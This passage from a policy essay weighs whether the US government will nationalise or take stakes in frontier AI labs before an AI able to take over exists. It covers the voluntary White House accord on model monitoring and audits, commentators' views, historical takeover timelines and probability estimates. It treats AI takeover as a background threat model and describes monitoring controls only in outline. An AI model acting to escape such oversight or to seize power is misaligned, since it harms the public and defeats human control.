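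Trump later told TIME "I might" when asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source had told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of checks:

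- internal controls that monitor a model during training and deployment, especially for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, and the government does not appoint the auditors, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The reports go to the company's own directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*.

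This is the best evidence against an early takeover. Lab leaders had been warning in public that development was moving too fast, which gave Trump an obvious opportunity to demand more control, but he left control with the companies. The accord could still make later government control easier, because auditors and board committees would produce records that a future government could demand, and a law could make the outside evaluators accountable to the federal government.

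### Who expects it, who wants it and who objects

In March 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicted that AI companies would bring nationalisation on themselves if they took away white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Elon Musk of xAI called this a "good point". Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. Futurism, a technology news site, reported all three remarks. Karp sells software to the Pentagon and was criticising companies that might refuse to do so, so his prediction was also a warning to them.

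By contrast, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major frontier companies and others would replace any that failed. A bailout is one of the easiest ways for a government to end up owning a company, so his view also makes nationalisation less likely.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies so that it can share in the wealth.

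Adam Thierer rejects all of this in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people discover which ideas work through competition between firms, and that even partial government ownership would lead officials to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. If he is right, a government takeover of AI companies meant to keep the United States ahead of China could cause it to lose its lead. His argument is less convincing for a project that is close to being able to take over, because rival firms trying risky ideas may discover too late which ones were safe.

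Few of these people are thinking about how to stop a Chinese project. Most care about jobs, wealth, military contracts or the power of billionaires. If the government took over the labs for those reasons, it might have no plan to guard the weights or to use the labs' knowledge against a rival, so the takeover would help less in stopping a rival's project than its scale suggests.

### How fast a takeover could happen

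Past takeovers have taken anything from days to well over a year.

| Case | How long it took | Why it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1917 | Nearly nine months from American entry into the First World War | A 1916 law allowed it in wartime |
| Atomic programme, 1945–47 | Almost 17 months from Hiroshima to control by the new commission | The government already owned nearly everything |
| Steel mills, 1952 | One order, which a court overturned within eight weeks | No law supported it |
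| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Less than six weeks from a new law to government control | The mortgage companies were failing |
| AIG, 2008 | A few days | The insurer needed $85 billion at once |

The quick takeovers that lasted happened during a crisis, when either a law already allowed them or the owner had no alternative. A frontier lab whose investors value it at hundreds of billions of dollars has alternatives. It could lose them if the AI boom collapsed, since the labs have promised enormous sums for computing. Washington might then acquire one cheaply, despite Sacks's promise, but probably at a time when people were less worried about superintelligence.

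Brundage's 2027 forecast for highly capable AI leaves almost no time to pass a new law. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might fail. If creating a state monopoly took as long as it did for atomic energy, the process would have had to start in October 2026 to finish by March 2028, but Congress spent that autumn on chip controls.

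Washington might have months or years between the arrival of an automated researcher and that of an AI that could take over. Officials could use that time well if they already had a bill drafted and knew what would trigger it. Otherwise they would have to recognise the danger, agree on a law and reorganise the labs while progress was speeding up, which is much the same problem they would face with a Chinese project.

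Partial control is more likely than full control, because some of it already exists. The government has vetoed one release and limited another, and it will very probably still have those powers when the first AI system capable of a takeover is near. It also seems quite possible that the government will take a minority stake in at least one lab before then. There is perhaps a one in four chance that it will take operational control, with officials deciding what a lab trains and who may enter the building. A war with China or an AI accident that killed many people could quickly raise that chance.

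The United States seems unlikely to take full ownership of a leading lab before AI is able to take over, but the chance is higher if that AI takes longer to develop. If the chance were 2 per cent a year, it would be about 4 per cent over two years and 18 per cent over ten. Fast progress therefore makes state ownership by then less likely, even though it is the main reason people give for wanting the state to own the labs.
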